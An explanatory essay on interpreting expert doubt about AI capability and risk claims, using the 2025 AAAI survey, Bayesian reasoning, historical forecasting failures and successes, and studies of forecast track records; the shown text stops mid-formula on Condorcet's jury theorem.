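# When experts doubt claims about AI: how far their scepticism can be trusted

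## What does it mean to say that most experts doubt a claim about AI?

Researchers and other specialists often doubt claims about artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these are capability claims, which are statements that an AI system can do something now, or will be able to by some date or by some method. Others are risk claims, which are statements that AI has some probability, stated or implied, of causing a particular harm. In public debate, people often answer both kinds by pointing to expert consensus, meaning broad agreement among people with relevant knowledge, as measured by a survey, a panel or the published literature. Arguing that a claim is false because most experts think so is called an appeal to consensus. The strength of such an appeal depends first on exactly what the experts doubted, and then on how reliable they are.

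In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a learned society, polled its community for a report on the future of AI research, and 475 people replied (AAAI, 2025). Among respondents, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The result led to headlines such as The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

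About 67% of the 475 respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. Roughly a fifth were students, and just over half lived in North America. AAAI notes in the same report that academics do not currently develop the leading models. Most respondents therefore had no product to sell and could not see unreleased work inside the companies.

The 76% is probably a share of fewer than 475 people. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* gives it as a share of all 475 respondents, which would make 361 doubters. But respondents chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems, where AAAI warns of self-selection. If the AGI questions drew the same share as the reasoning questions, about 200 people were doubters. The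 sample would still be a respectable size, but it would include only people who chose to answer.

The 76% figure doesn't measure views on when AGI might arrive, whether some new method could produce it, or whether it would do harm. The report's chapter on embodied AI finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to machines with human-level performance or beyond. Almost 62% of those who answered on reasoning thought that human-level reasoning would need at least half of its techniques to be symbolic, that is, built on explicit rules and logic. Many respondents therefore had a different method in mind rather than thinking the goal impossible. The Decoder reports that 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop, which they would be unlikely to want if they thought AGI harmless or impossible.

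### Five kinds of doubt

"Most experts doubt it" can mean at least five different things when the subject is AI:

- Doubt about possibility: nobody could ever build the thing, by any means.
- Doubt about a date: it will not exist by the time someone has named.
- Doubt about a method: a particular technique will not get there.
- Doubt about a result: a reported achievement is not real, for instance because the test was faulty or the system had seen the answers beforehand.
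- Doubt about danger: the thing would not do the harm that people fear, or not on that scale.

The AAAI figure expresses doubt about a method. It would bear on the rest only with further premises, and usually nobody supplies them.

These doubts are independent, except that a proof that an ability is impossible would also rule out every predicted date, every proposed method and every reported success. By contrast, if a company's record score turns out to rest on leaked answers, the public loses one piece of evidence that the ability exists, but the ability may still arrive next year by the same method. Doubt about danger is even less tied to the others, because a system far short of AGI can do harm, whether or not scaling leads to general intelligence. The AAAI report's chapter on ethics and safety mentions romance scammers who use AI to change their faces during video calls, and a system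 for designing compounds that generated highly toxic molecules once researchers flipped the sign of its objective.

The slide from method to date is harder to notice. Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), sets out a popular version of it. Large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can never be AGI; AGI therefore needs a new paradigm; therefore it is too far off to worry about. Alexander lets the first two steps pass and attacks the last. He dates the transformer, the network design on which LLMs run, to 2017, nine years before he wrote, and modern deep learning to 2010, sixteen years before. He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted T years can expect to last about T more. In a common mathematical form of the rule, the chance of waiting longer than another t years is

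T / (T + t).

This chance is one half when t = T, so the median wait is nine years for an advance as big as the transformer and sixteen for one as big as deep learning. It is three quarters when t = T/3, so there is a 25% chance that the advance arrives within three years in the first case and within a little over five in the second. Alexander gives these figures and points out that they are about as short as the timelines of people who expect LLMs alone to suffice.

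The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on very little data. A base rate is how often something happens in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. Alexander's reference class for "an advance as big as the transformer" has only one member. His list of landmarks also has a gap between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. Anyone who took that gap as typical would expect to wait four decades, while anyone who counted the chatbot training methods of 2022 and the step-by-step reasoning of 2024, both also on his list, would expect to wait two or three years. A new paradigm also isn't the same thing as AGI, which might need two of them. Alexander does consider whether discoveries get harder over time, and replies that growth in the number of researchers roughly cancels the effect.

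The argument shows that "LLMs will not get there" implies "not soon" only if we add a premise about how long new methods take to appear, which is different from showing that AGI is near. The 76% figure is not evidence for or against that premise.

### "Not shown" and "shown to be false"

A second confusion is between doubting a claim because the evidence so far fails to establish it and doubting it because the evidence rules it out. The chapter on reasoning in the AAAI report describes the reasoning of LLMs as "plausible", with no guarantee that any given conclusion follows. This is the first kind of doubt. It would be a mistake to read it as a demonstration that these models cannot reason correctly, which the panel does not offer. Believers make the reverse mistake when they conclude that human-level robots can be built because researchers have so far met no intrinsic obstacle to them.

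All the same, a failure to show something can count against it, sometimes heavily. If a hundred competent teams look for an effect that ought to be easy to find, and find nothing, the effect is probably not there. If nobody has looked, or if the available tests could not have detected it, the silence tells us almost nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this precise. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then

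new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose someone gives a capability claim a 20% chance of being true, then learns that most experts doubt it. If, to use invented figures, a majority of experts doubts 80% of the false claims of this sort and 40% of the true ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.8, or one half. The odds go from 1 to 4 to 1 to 8, and the probability falls from 20% to about 11%. But if experts in the field doubt nearly everything new, including 90% of the false claims and 80% of the true ones, the ratio is about 0.89 and the probability falls only to about 18%. A newspaper would report in both cases that most experts doubt the claim. The probability falls less in the second case because those experts would more often have doubted a true claim, which can be judged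 from their record but not from the size of the majority.

The ratio also changes with the claim. The AAAI result is direct evidence about whether scaling up current approaches will yield AGI. The ratio must be closer to 1 for the claim that AGI will arrive by 2040 by any method, but it should not be exactly 1, because current approaches are one possible route and doubt about them somewhat lowers the overall probability. The result is close to irrelevant to the claim that criminals will make good use of AI.

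Old odds usually start from a base rate, which depends heavily on the choice of reference class, as it did for Alexander. "Technologies that experts called impossible" and "technologies that companies promised within five years" are both reasonable classes for AGI, and they may well give very different starting odds. Anyone who picks only one of them has partly decided the matter before looking at any evidence about AI.

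### What a word like "unlikely" leaves out

It would help to know how well calibrated the respondents are, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match outcomes. If a well-calibrated person gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten should happen. Nobody can check the calibration of an answer like "unlikely", because it contains no number. One respondent may have meant 3% and another 30%. The survey records both as the same answer, although the difference is large for anyone deciding whether to prepare for AGI.

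Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, state their probabilities, which others have scored. But they earned that record mostly on geopolitical questions with short horizons, so it is not obvious how much of their skill carries over to a technology that may be decades away. AI researchers know the field, but few of them have a forecasting record that anyone could examine.

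Numerical answers can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), describes a test in which respondents estimated the odds of human extinction by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered with a one-in-so-many chance, and the question came with examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Such effects are probably worst for very small probabilities, but a difference this large is a reason to check the questionnaire before quoting a survey's result.

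### How people have used the survey

Fortune (2025) reported the AAAI result in an article about the dates that company heads had given for AGI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had said it could come as early as 2026. The article also quoted Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who held that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up LLMs, and it added that most academics in the field appeared to agree with him. That is a fair use of the result, but it doesn't answer Amodei, because the respondents had judged a method and he had predicted a date. His date could be wrong even if scaling works, and it could be right even if scaling alone isn't enough, provided someone quickly finds what else is needed.

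Other outlets went further than the respondents had. Live Science's headline changed "unlikely" to a "dead end". Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End*, applied the phrase to the industry's spending, though an AI system could repay its cost many times over without being AGI. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* presented the same survey as good news, focusing on how respondents wanted to pursue AGI and on the lack of majority support for halting the research. The survey contains both sets of answers, and the headline depended on which set the writer put first.

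Critics have also cited the question as an example of a badly posed one. Neither of its main terms has a settled meaning. The Decoder notes that the field has no formal definition of AGI and no agreed test for it. Live Science took "scaling up current AI approaches" to mean scaling up LLMs, while TechSpot took it to mean adding computing power and data to current models. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports a related result in which the vast majority said that neural networks alone would not be enough to match human intelligence, a much broader doubt than one about LLMs.

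The ambiguity could change the answers. Two researchers might both expect AGI to come from today's language models, trained at larger scale and joined to a program that checks their logic. If one sees the checker as a small addition to a current approach and the other sees it as a new approach, the first will tick "likely" and the second "unlikely", even though they expect the same machine. Nobody knows how many of the 76% were in the second researcher's position. The ambiguity therefore does not show that the sceptics were really a minority, but it does make the figure a poor guide to what respondents expected to happen.

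A better question would name an ability, a date and a test. One suitable measure is an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a time horizon of two hours at 50% finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. One could ask researchers for the probability that, by the end of 2028, some system will have a time horizon of one working month at 50% on a fixed set of software tasks. This covers far less than "AGI" does, and success on software would leave plenty of room for doubt about other intellectual work. But an answer of 5% would be a definite claim that anyone could check in January 2029.

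## How often have experts been wrong when they called a technology impossible?

How far expert doubt can be trusted depends on the experts' record. People who distrust expert opinion on AI often call that record terrible, citing a few famous stories about atomic energy and flight. The stories are largely accurate, but several have lost important details in retelling. Even the accurate ones can't show how often experts are wrong, because that also depends on how many of their doubts were correct.

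### Atomic energy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The Times reported him as saying that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power "was talking moonshine". *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* (2024) also quotes his preceding words, in which he accepted that a single reaction might release far more energy than the proton that caused it. He objected that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way".

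He was right about the method he had in mind. As *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, points out, he was discussing reactions set off by the proton beam of a brand-new accelerator. Protons and atomic nuclei both carry positive charge and repel each other, so nearly all the protons lose their energy without causing a reaction. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that accelerating each proton takes one unit of energy, and that one proton in a million causes a reaction, which releases 30 units. The accelerator would then use a million units of energy to release 30.

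The step that failed was the one from this method to every method. In Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, the physicist Leo Szilard recalled reading about the speech in the newspapers and thinking it over as he walked through London. Crossing Southampton Row, he realised that if some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it could keep a reaction going. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them, and a reaction of this kind would produce its own projectiles. If each neutron leads on average to k further neutrons that cause reactions in their turn, then one neutron becomes

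kⁿ

neutrons after n rounds. With k = 2, eighty rounds give about 10²⁴. With k below 1, the reaction dies out. Rutherford's calculation in effect had k = 0, because every reaction needed a fresh proton from the machine.

When Szilard thought of the chain reaction, he had only worked out a condition that some element might meet, and he didn't know of one that did. The popular version, in which he proved Rutherford wrong within a day, overstates this. The date is also uncertain, because Szilard told the story twice with slightly differing details, as BBC's *A Point of View* notes. He first favoured beryllium, which looked unstable only because a published value for the mass of helium was wrong. Other physicists showed little interest, and Patrick Blackett told him that he would have no luck in England with "such fantastic ideas". Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and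 assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After indium failed as well, he wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work.

Weeks later Szilard heard that Otto Hahn in Berlin had found that uranium nuclei split in two when they absorbed neutrons, and he cancelled the withdrawal of his patent. For five years Rutherford's doubt had been right about every reaction that anyone had shown to work, and Szilard had been wrong about both of the elements he pursued.

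Rutherford did sometimes claim more than his calculation could support. According to a biography quoted in a footnote to the memoir, he said that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy to any commercially useful extent. The inefficiency of proton beams is hardly a reason to doubt that such control was possible at all. But this may not have been his real opinion. *Advent calendar #23* reports the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and deliberately played down atomic energy to delay it.

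The second story concerns Enrico Fermi, who was working at Columbia University in New York when the news about uranium arrived early in 1939. Szilard feared that splitting uranium might release neutrons and so make a bomb possible, and he asked their colleague Isidor Rabi to raise the matter with Fermi. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of a book about AI risk, retells the exchange. Fermi first answered "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, and when asked what that meant, he said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it".

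Fermi had some grounds for caution. A chain reaction was possible only if splitting uranium released neutrons and enough of them split other nuclei, and nobody had yet shown even that the neutrons existed. Szilard and Walter Zinn looked for them on 3 March 1939 and found them in an afternoon. According to *The atomic bomb* (2026), Fermi was in charge of the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

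Fermi gave a one-in-ten chance to something that then happened, which doesn't show that his reasoning was wrong or his estimate badly calibrated. His wording was the worse failure, since most people would take "remote possibility" to mean far less than 10%. Szilard later recalled that they also disagreed about what caution required, which they could have done even if they agreed on the 10%. Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

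### Flight

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of his time, argued in magazine articles in 1901 and 1903 that heavier-than-air flight was not a practical prospect. His main argument was that doubling a machine's length without changing its shape gives it four times the wing area but eight times the weight, so a design that works at the size of a bird should fail at the size of a man. He also objected that a machine held up by its own speed would fall as soon as it stopped. The Wright brothers flew less than two months after the second article.

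The scaling rule is correct, but it doesn't lead to his conclusion. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing area and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. Doubling the length multiplies S by four. Flying about 41% faster doubles v², and the two together multiply the lift by eight, which matches the weight. The larger machine needs a more powerful engine for its weight, and petrol engines were already becoming light enough. As for stopping, a pilot can touch down while the machine is still moving and let it slow on the ground. Newcomb was careful to limit his claim to known materials, machinery and forces, but known ones turned out to be enough.

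Wilbur Wright himself made the remark about flight that people now quote most often. In a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, he said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for 50 years, and that two years later they were flying. *Failures in technology forecasting?* (Aird, 2020) takes the quotation from a footnote in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Wright gave no reasons in the passage, but the brothers' 1901 glider had produced much less lift than they had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and found that a standard figure for air pressure was about 50% too high. If the glider's poor lift prompted the remark, Wright mistook an error in the data for evidence of how hard flying was.

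Arthur C. Clarke, the science fiction writer, sorted such mistakes into two kinds in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a failure of nerve, the doubter has all the relevant facts but won't accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the doubter reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital one that is still undiscovered. Clarke's examples included Newcomb for the first and Rutherford for the second. People can detect a failure of nerve at the time by checking whether the doubter's conclusion follows from the known facts. They can't detect a failure of imagination at the time, because nobody in 1933 could have listed nuclear fission among the things Rutherford had overlooked. They could only have noticed that he was ruling out all methods based on evidence about one.

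Clarke also proposed a law that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says it is impossible, he is very probably wrong. "Very probably" is a claim about frequency, but Clarke supported it only with examples and did not count how often such scientists had been wrong.

### The dispute over what the stories show

Ord, a philosopher who works on risks to humanity's survival, uses the stories to argue that a confident denial by eminent scientists is a good reason to be sceptical of a technology, "but not to bet our lives against it".

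In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of disaster from advanced AI, draws a stronger lesson from the same cases. He argues that "fifty years away" usually means "I don't see how to do it", which feels the same to a researcher whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. He adds that progress depends on what the best-informed people know, so the problem will look harder to everyone else than it does to them. He concedes that people also said flight was decades away when it was. He is therefore claiming that such statements contain little information about timing, not that they are usually wrong. In the terms used earlier, their likelihood ratio is close to 1. If he is right, an expert who says "decades" should leave us unsure about the date and gives us no reason to expect the breakthrough soon.

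Aird agreed with much of what Ord and Yudkowsky concluded and set out to test only their cases. He objected that Rutherford's forecast helped to defeat itself, because it irritated Szilard into looking for a way round it. That makes the mistake look less astonishing than if the discovery had just happened to come the next morning. One commenter replied that this makes the mistake worse, because Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his own dismissal would set off the discovery, which shows how unpredictable technology is. The commenter seems right, at least for forecasts prominent enough to provoke someone, and Aird partly gave way. He still thought it possible that Rutherford was hiding his real view. Ord answers in a footnote that the public still couldn't trust the assertion.

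Aird points out that Fermi may not have made a forecasting error at all, since he gave a probability of 10%. Yudkowsky writes that Fermi "voiced 90% confidence that it was impossible", which is roughly the same number but sounds like a flat denial. The commenters replied that a listener who hears "remote possibility" is misled whether the error is in the estimate or the wording. They also replied that Fermi's number hardly matters, since he plainly lacked most of the information he needed to settle the question, only four years before he oversaw the reactor. The first reply is a good reason to ask experts for numbers. The second supports wide uncertainty about new technology, but it doesn't show that experts tend to be too doubtful.

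Aird found the Wright story weaker still. The only evidence is Wright's own account, seven years later, of a private remark to his brother. He might have embellished the story for his audience, misremembered it, or been venting his frustration in 1901. It is also unclear what we can learn about considered public forecasts from such a remark. Aird also doubted the long lists of scientists who supposedly called flight impossible. He looked up the first and last quotations on one list and found support only for the first.

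Yudkowsky notes that most people learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Aird replied that governments had deliberately hidden that work, whereas AI research was fairly open when Aird was writing. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his AI forecasts, commented that AI research might well be closed by the time the important advances came.

Another commenter made what may be the best criticism of Aird's approach. With enough ingenuity, one can excuse almost any failed prediction as private, badly worded or not quite serious, and the average expert prediction of the twentieth century was probably no better. Anyone who excludes failures for these reasons must also exclude successes with the same flaws, such as a correct prediction, made only in private, that a machine would never work.

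Aird's last objection is that there are only four cases, and that the people who chose them were looking for experts who had been wrong. This objection doesn't depend on the details of the cases.

### Doubters who were right

One could make an equally striking list of technologies that experts were right to call impossible. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual motion machines. At the time it had little more to go on than a long series of failures and some general mechanics. In the middle of the next century, physicists established the conservation of energy, which rules out any machine that puts out more energy than it takes in, whatever its design. No such machine has worked in the 250 years since the Academy's announcement.

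In the 1960s Boris Deryagin, a respected Soviet chemist, and his colleagues described what looked like a new form of water, which condensed in very narrow glass tubes. It was syrupy, froze at a lower temperature than ordinary water and boiled at a higher one. Other laboratories repeated the work and named the substance polywater. Sceptics asked why the oceans hadn't turned into polywater long ago if it was more stable, and suspected the tubes were dirty. Denis Rousseau, a chemist at Bell Laboratories, then showed that human sweat had much the same infrared spectrum as polywater. In 1973 Deryagin accepted that impurities explained the results.

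Physicists raised similar doubts about cold fusion. In March 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that they had fused deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in a tabletop cell at about room temperature. Their evidence was heat that they couldn't explain by chemistry. Physicists knew that about half of deuterium fusion reactions release a neutron, so one watt of heat from fusion should come with about a trillion neutrons a second. That would endanger anyone near the cell, but the chemists were in good health. Other laboratories couldn't reliably reproduce the heat or the neutrons. Later that year, a US Department of Energy panel reported finding no convincing evidence of useful energy from cold fusion.

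These doubters either relied on a law that applied to every version of the proposal, or named something that had to follow if the claim was true, looked for it and didn't find it. Either way, they did more than say they couldn't see how the thing would work. In the case of polywater, they also had another explanation that anyone could test. By contrast, Rutherford's argument excluded only one kind of reaction, and Wright, as far as anyone knows, based his doubts only on a bad season with a glider.

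The contrast is easier to draw in hindsight. Newcomb thought that he too had a general law, and the scaling rule really is general, but it took some care to see that it didn't imply what he thought. Two of the three claims were also reports of something already done, which an observer can check in a way that nobody could check a claim about what might be possible in 1953. Even so, the difference in the arguments is more informative than either list, because a reader can look for it before knowing the outcome.

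### Why a list of failures gives no rate

A book could collect 20 stories of proposals that succeeded after experts dismissed them, but readers couldn't work out how often the experts were wrong without knowing how many proposals they dismissed in total. The error rate would be 2% if the experts had dismissed 1,000 proposals, and 50% if they had dismissed only 40.

The quality of the proposals matters as much as their number. If 900 of the 1,000 were designs for perpetual motion, and all 20 successes came from the remaining 100, then experts were wrong about a fifth of the serious proposals. The overall error rate of 2% would be accurate but of little use for judging a serious proposal.

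People also confuse two rates. The table continues the first example and adds 200 proposals that experts took seriously. All its numbers are invented.

| | Later worked | Never worked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts dismissed it | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Experts took it seriously | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 100 | 1,100 | 1,200 |

Of the proposals that experts dismissed, 2% later worked (top row), and this is the figure that matters when deciding about a proposal they have just dismissed. Their record looks worse to someone who studies only the technologies that worked, because experts had dismissed 20 out of 100 of those. They also dismissed 89% of what never worked, so a dismissal has a likelihood ratio of about 0.22 (20% divided by 89%) and lowers the chance of success from 8% to 2%. These experts are well worth listening to, even though they missed some of the technologies that worked.

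Kokotajlo's defence of selected examples, in the comments on Aird's post, concerns the 20 out of 100. He observed that even hand-picked cases are informative if they come from a small enough set. If history contains only about 100 important technologies, and atomic weapons and aircraft are two of them, then at least 2% of important technologies took almost the whole world by surprise. This is a valid way to get a minimum from a biased sample, and Aird accepted it. But the minimum depends on how many technologies count as important, and Kokotajlo admitted he had no principled way to decide that. It also measures how often technologies that do arrive come as a surprise, rather than how often the things that experts dismiss end up arriving.

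He also suggested a better sample. AI Impacts, a research group, had collected technologies that broke sharply from earlier trends, and one could check how many of them had surprised experts at the time. That sample would still favour surprises, but it would not have been chosen to embarrass experts.

A hand-picked case is much weaker evidence than a random one. Take Fermi's 10%, and compare two hypotheses about experts who say "10%": they are well calibrated, or they are far too doubtful and such events really happen half the time. If we pick one such forecast at random and the event happened, that outcome was five times as likely under the second hypothesis, which is fairly good evidence for it. Now suppose someone searched 50 such forecasts for one where the event happened. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, if the experts are well calibrated, and practically 100%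 if they are not. The ratio is so close to 1 that the same story is now almost no evidence that experts are too doubtful.

Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion after growing tired of people who dismissed the dangers of AI by pointing to an old fear that came to nothing, such as the fear of coffee. He thought one false alarm obviously couldn't show that the next was false. Then he remembered liking an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, which used Rutherford and Szilard to warn against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. Russell's argument seemed to have the same form, that experts were wrong once and so may be wrong now.

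Alexander tried several ways of rescuing both arguments. The example may be meant to prove that such mistakes can happen, but then it refutes only the few people who claim to be absolutely certain. (Hearing that someone once won the lottery wouldn't make anyone less sure of losing it.) It may be meant to call to mind many similar examples, but then the speaker needs to give some reason to think that mistaken denials outnumber correct ones, such as denials of perpetual motion, and people rarely do. Or it may be one piece of evidence among many, in which case its weight depends on how the speaker found it, and an example that somebody went looking for is almost no evidence. Alexander ended up unsure why such arguments persuade anyone, including himself. He also noted that the coffee example doesn't even show that the fear was mistaken, since the kings who feared coffeehouses thought they bred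 revolution, and some coffeehouses did.

His test is fair to both sides, and it doesn't undermine Ord's use of the stories. Ord's argument requires only that confident experts are sometimes wrong, and that "sometimes" is too often when the stakes are high enough. An error rate of 2% that would be excellent in a patent office would be alarming in a nuclear power station. People commonly cite the stories as a reason to think that a particular doubt is probably mistaken, and that argument fails.

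### What the systematic studies found

The obvious remedy is to collect a large number of forecasts without regard to how they turned out, and then score them. Several researchers have done this, but most started from lists of things that forecasters expected to happen. Scoring these lists can show where forecasters were too optimistic, but not where they were too sceptical, because the lists leave out what the forecasters thought impossible.

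The best-known example is the list of 100 technical innovations in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000*. Richard Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable success to "What were they thinking?", and averaged the ratings. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts were accurate. Cheap worldwide communication, the business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to the home scored best, while human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

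Luke Muehlhauser, who studied forecasting for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, also worked out how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. That might be a loose remark, but they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, five to one in favour, is a probability of 83%. The main list must have seemed likelier than that, but 45% of it came true. This is strong evidence that Kahn and Wiener were too optimistic in one famous book, but it doesn't show how reliable experts' doubts are. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 items, so we can't tell whether the hits were hard to foresee.

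*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), from the US Army Research Laboratory, reports a much better score for military forecasts. It covers 81 statements about the year 2020 from five sources, including a novel, published in the 1990s or just after. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, which meant that someone had tested a complete system, was selling it or had put it to use, if only as an experiment. They could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76, with 0.87 for forecasts about gathering and handling information and 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright had found a similar gap, with about 80% of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communications correct and less than half in other fields.

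The 0.76 may be too high, because the judges worked for the Army and had to interpret vague statements, and many of the forecasts, such as the wide use of computers on the battlefield, can't have been very daring in the 1990s. But Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "X may be available if research goes well" into "X will be available", which made the test harsher than the original forecasts deserved.

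The most interesting items for judging doubt are a handful of expert denials with a date attached. One of the five sources predicted that laser weapons and electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, that battery-driven battlefield vehicles would not be available, and that networks would not be able to distribute images on the battlefield. But the appendix lists these predictions without individual scores, so their accuracy can't be separated from the average. Kott and Perconti regard it as a profound limitation that they didn't count technologies that arrived without anyone having predicted them.

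They also describe a small study with a more suitable design. In 1981 forecasters predicted that nine developments in mental health care would occur and that nine others would not. Thirty years later, Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) judged five of the 18 predictions wrong, an accuracy of 72%. A researcher could use such a set to check whether most of the errors were in predictions that something would not happen. But the 72% figure combines both kinds of prediction, and five errors would be too few to settle much.

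Fye and colleagues (2013) used a stricter test and found far lower success rates. Each forecast named the year in which something would happen, and it counted as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of that year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event took place between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti report that, by this standard, about 38 or 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and only 14% of longer ones. A good deal of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from the scoring, since a technology that arrived ten years early would fail this test and pass the other. Forecasts that name a year could show whether forecasters were too doubtful, if events came early, or too hopeful, if events came late or never, but a success rate alone can't show this because it counts both errors as misses.

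Karnofsky wanted forecasters who had not been picked for being right. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he describes how the consultancy Arb Research scored the non-fiction predictions of three science fiction writers, most of which looked at least 30 years ahead. Leaving out ambiguous cases, Isaac Asimov was right 44% of the time, Robert Heinlein 32%, and Clarke, who wrote the law about elderly scientists, 47%. Karnofsky called this record "fine", a judgement that depends on how hard the predictions were. He was arguing at the time that AI could make this the most important century in history. Some of Heinlein's successes were denials, such as the prediction that there would be no time travel, and Karnofsky gave him little credit for these. Such cases make an error rate for doubt hard to interpret, because doubters can make theirs as low as they like by doubting absurd things.

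Karnofsky also summarises two assessments of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold predictions about computing. About as many of his 1999 predictions for 2009 were true as false. Of his 1999 predictions for 2019, 52% were plainly false, and the false or weakly false ones outnumbered the rest by nearly three to one. Most of these wrong predictions were too optimistic about dates, so on this evidence futurists who promise too much are at least as real as professors who scoff at new technology.

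After several years studying this literature, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it is hard to learn much of value from it. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use by 1988 can't be judged until someone defines "reliable". Others are precise, but nobody kept the figures needed to check them. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so their calibration can't be checked. There is usually no simpler method to compare the forecasts with, such as a poll of educated people or a straight line through past data. Most forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody planned to check their predictions later. Even where one method did better than another, the studies can't show why. Past forecasters may also have worked too differently from present ones for their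 results to carry over. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study to avoid some of these problems, but found it hard to learn from as well.

His list omits the problem that matters most here, which is that none of these studies starts with a set of things experts had dismissed and then checks how they turned out. Filling in the top row of the table would require such a study.

The closest evidence comes from research on energy costs. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021), Jing Meng and colleagues compared the ranges experts had given for the future cost of technologies such as solar panels with the costs observed in 2019, and with forecasts from statistical models that extended past trends. This comparison can show whether experts were too sceptical or too optimistic about progress. They were too sceptical, as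 costs mostly came in below their central estimates and often fell outside their ranges. The models' ranges contained the observed cost much more often, but the models also underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, driven by policy and markets, that neither the experts nor past data had captured.

It is a good study of a narrow kind of doubt. Everyone involved agreed that solar panels worked and would get cheaper, and the only question was how fast. The experts were too pessimistic about this, whereas Kahn and Wiener in 1967 and Kurzweil in 1999 were too optimistic, so adjusting all expert forecasts for pessimism would have improved the energy forecasts and made the other two sets worse.

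## When is agreement among experts strong evidence?

The value of agreement among experts depends on how good they are at the kind of question being asked, and on whether each of them contributes something the others don't. The historical record doesn't supply a single correction that applies to every expert opinion.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes as the first and simplest theorem of its kind. A group has to choose between two answers, only one of them right, and goes with the majority. Each member has the same chance p of being right. The members are also independent, which means that once we know the right answer, learning that one member missed it tells us nothing about the others. The chance that exactly k out of n members are right is then

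C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n.

If 11 judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. Larger groups strengthen both effects. With 475 judges, the majority is almost certain to be right at 60% and almost certain to be wrong at 40%.

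The same premises give the weight of a particular vote. If judges are right with probability p whether the claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is

(p / (1 − p))ᵈ,

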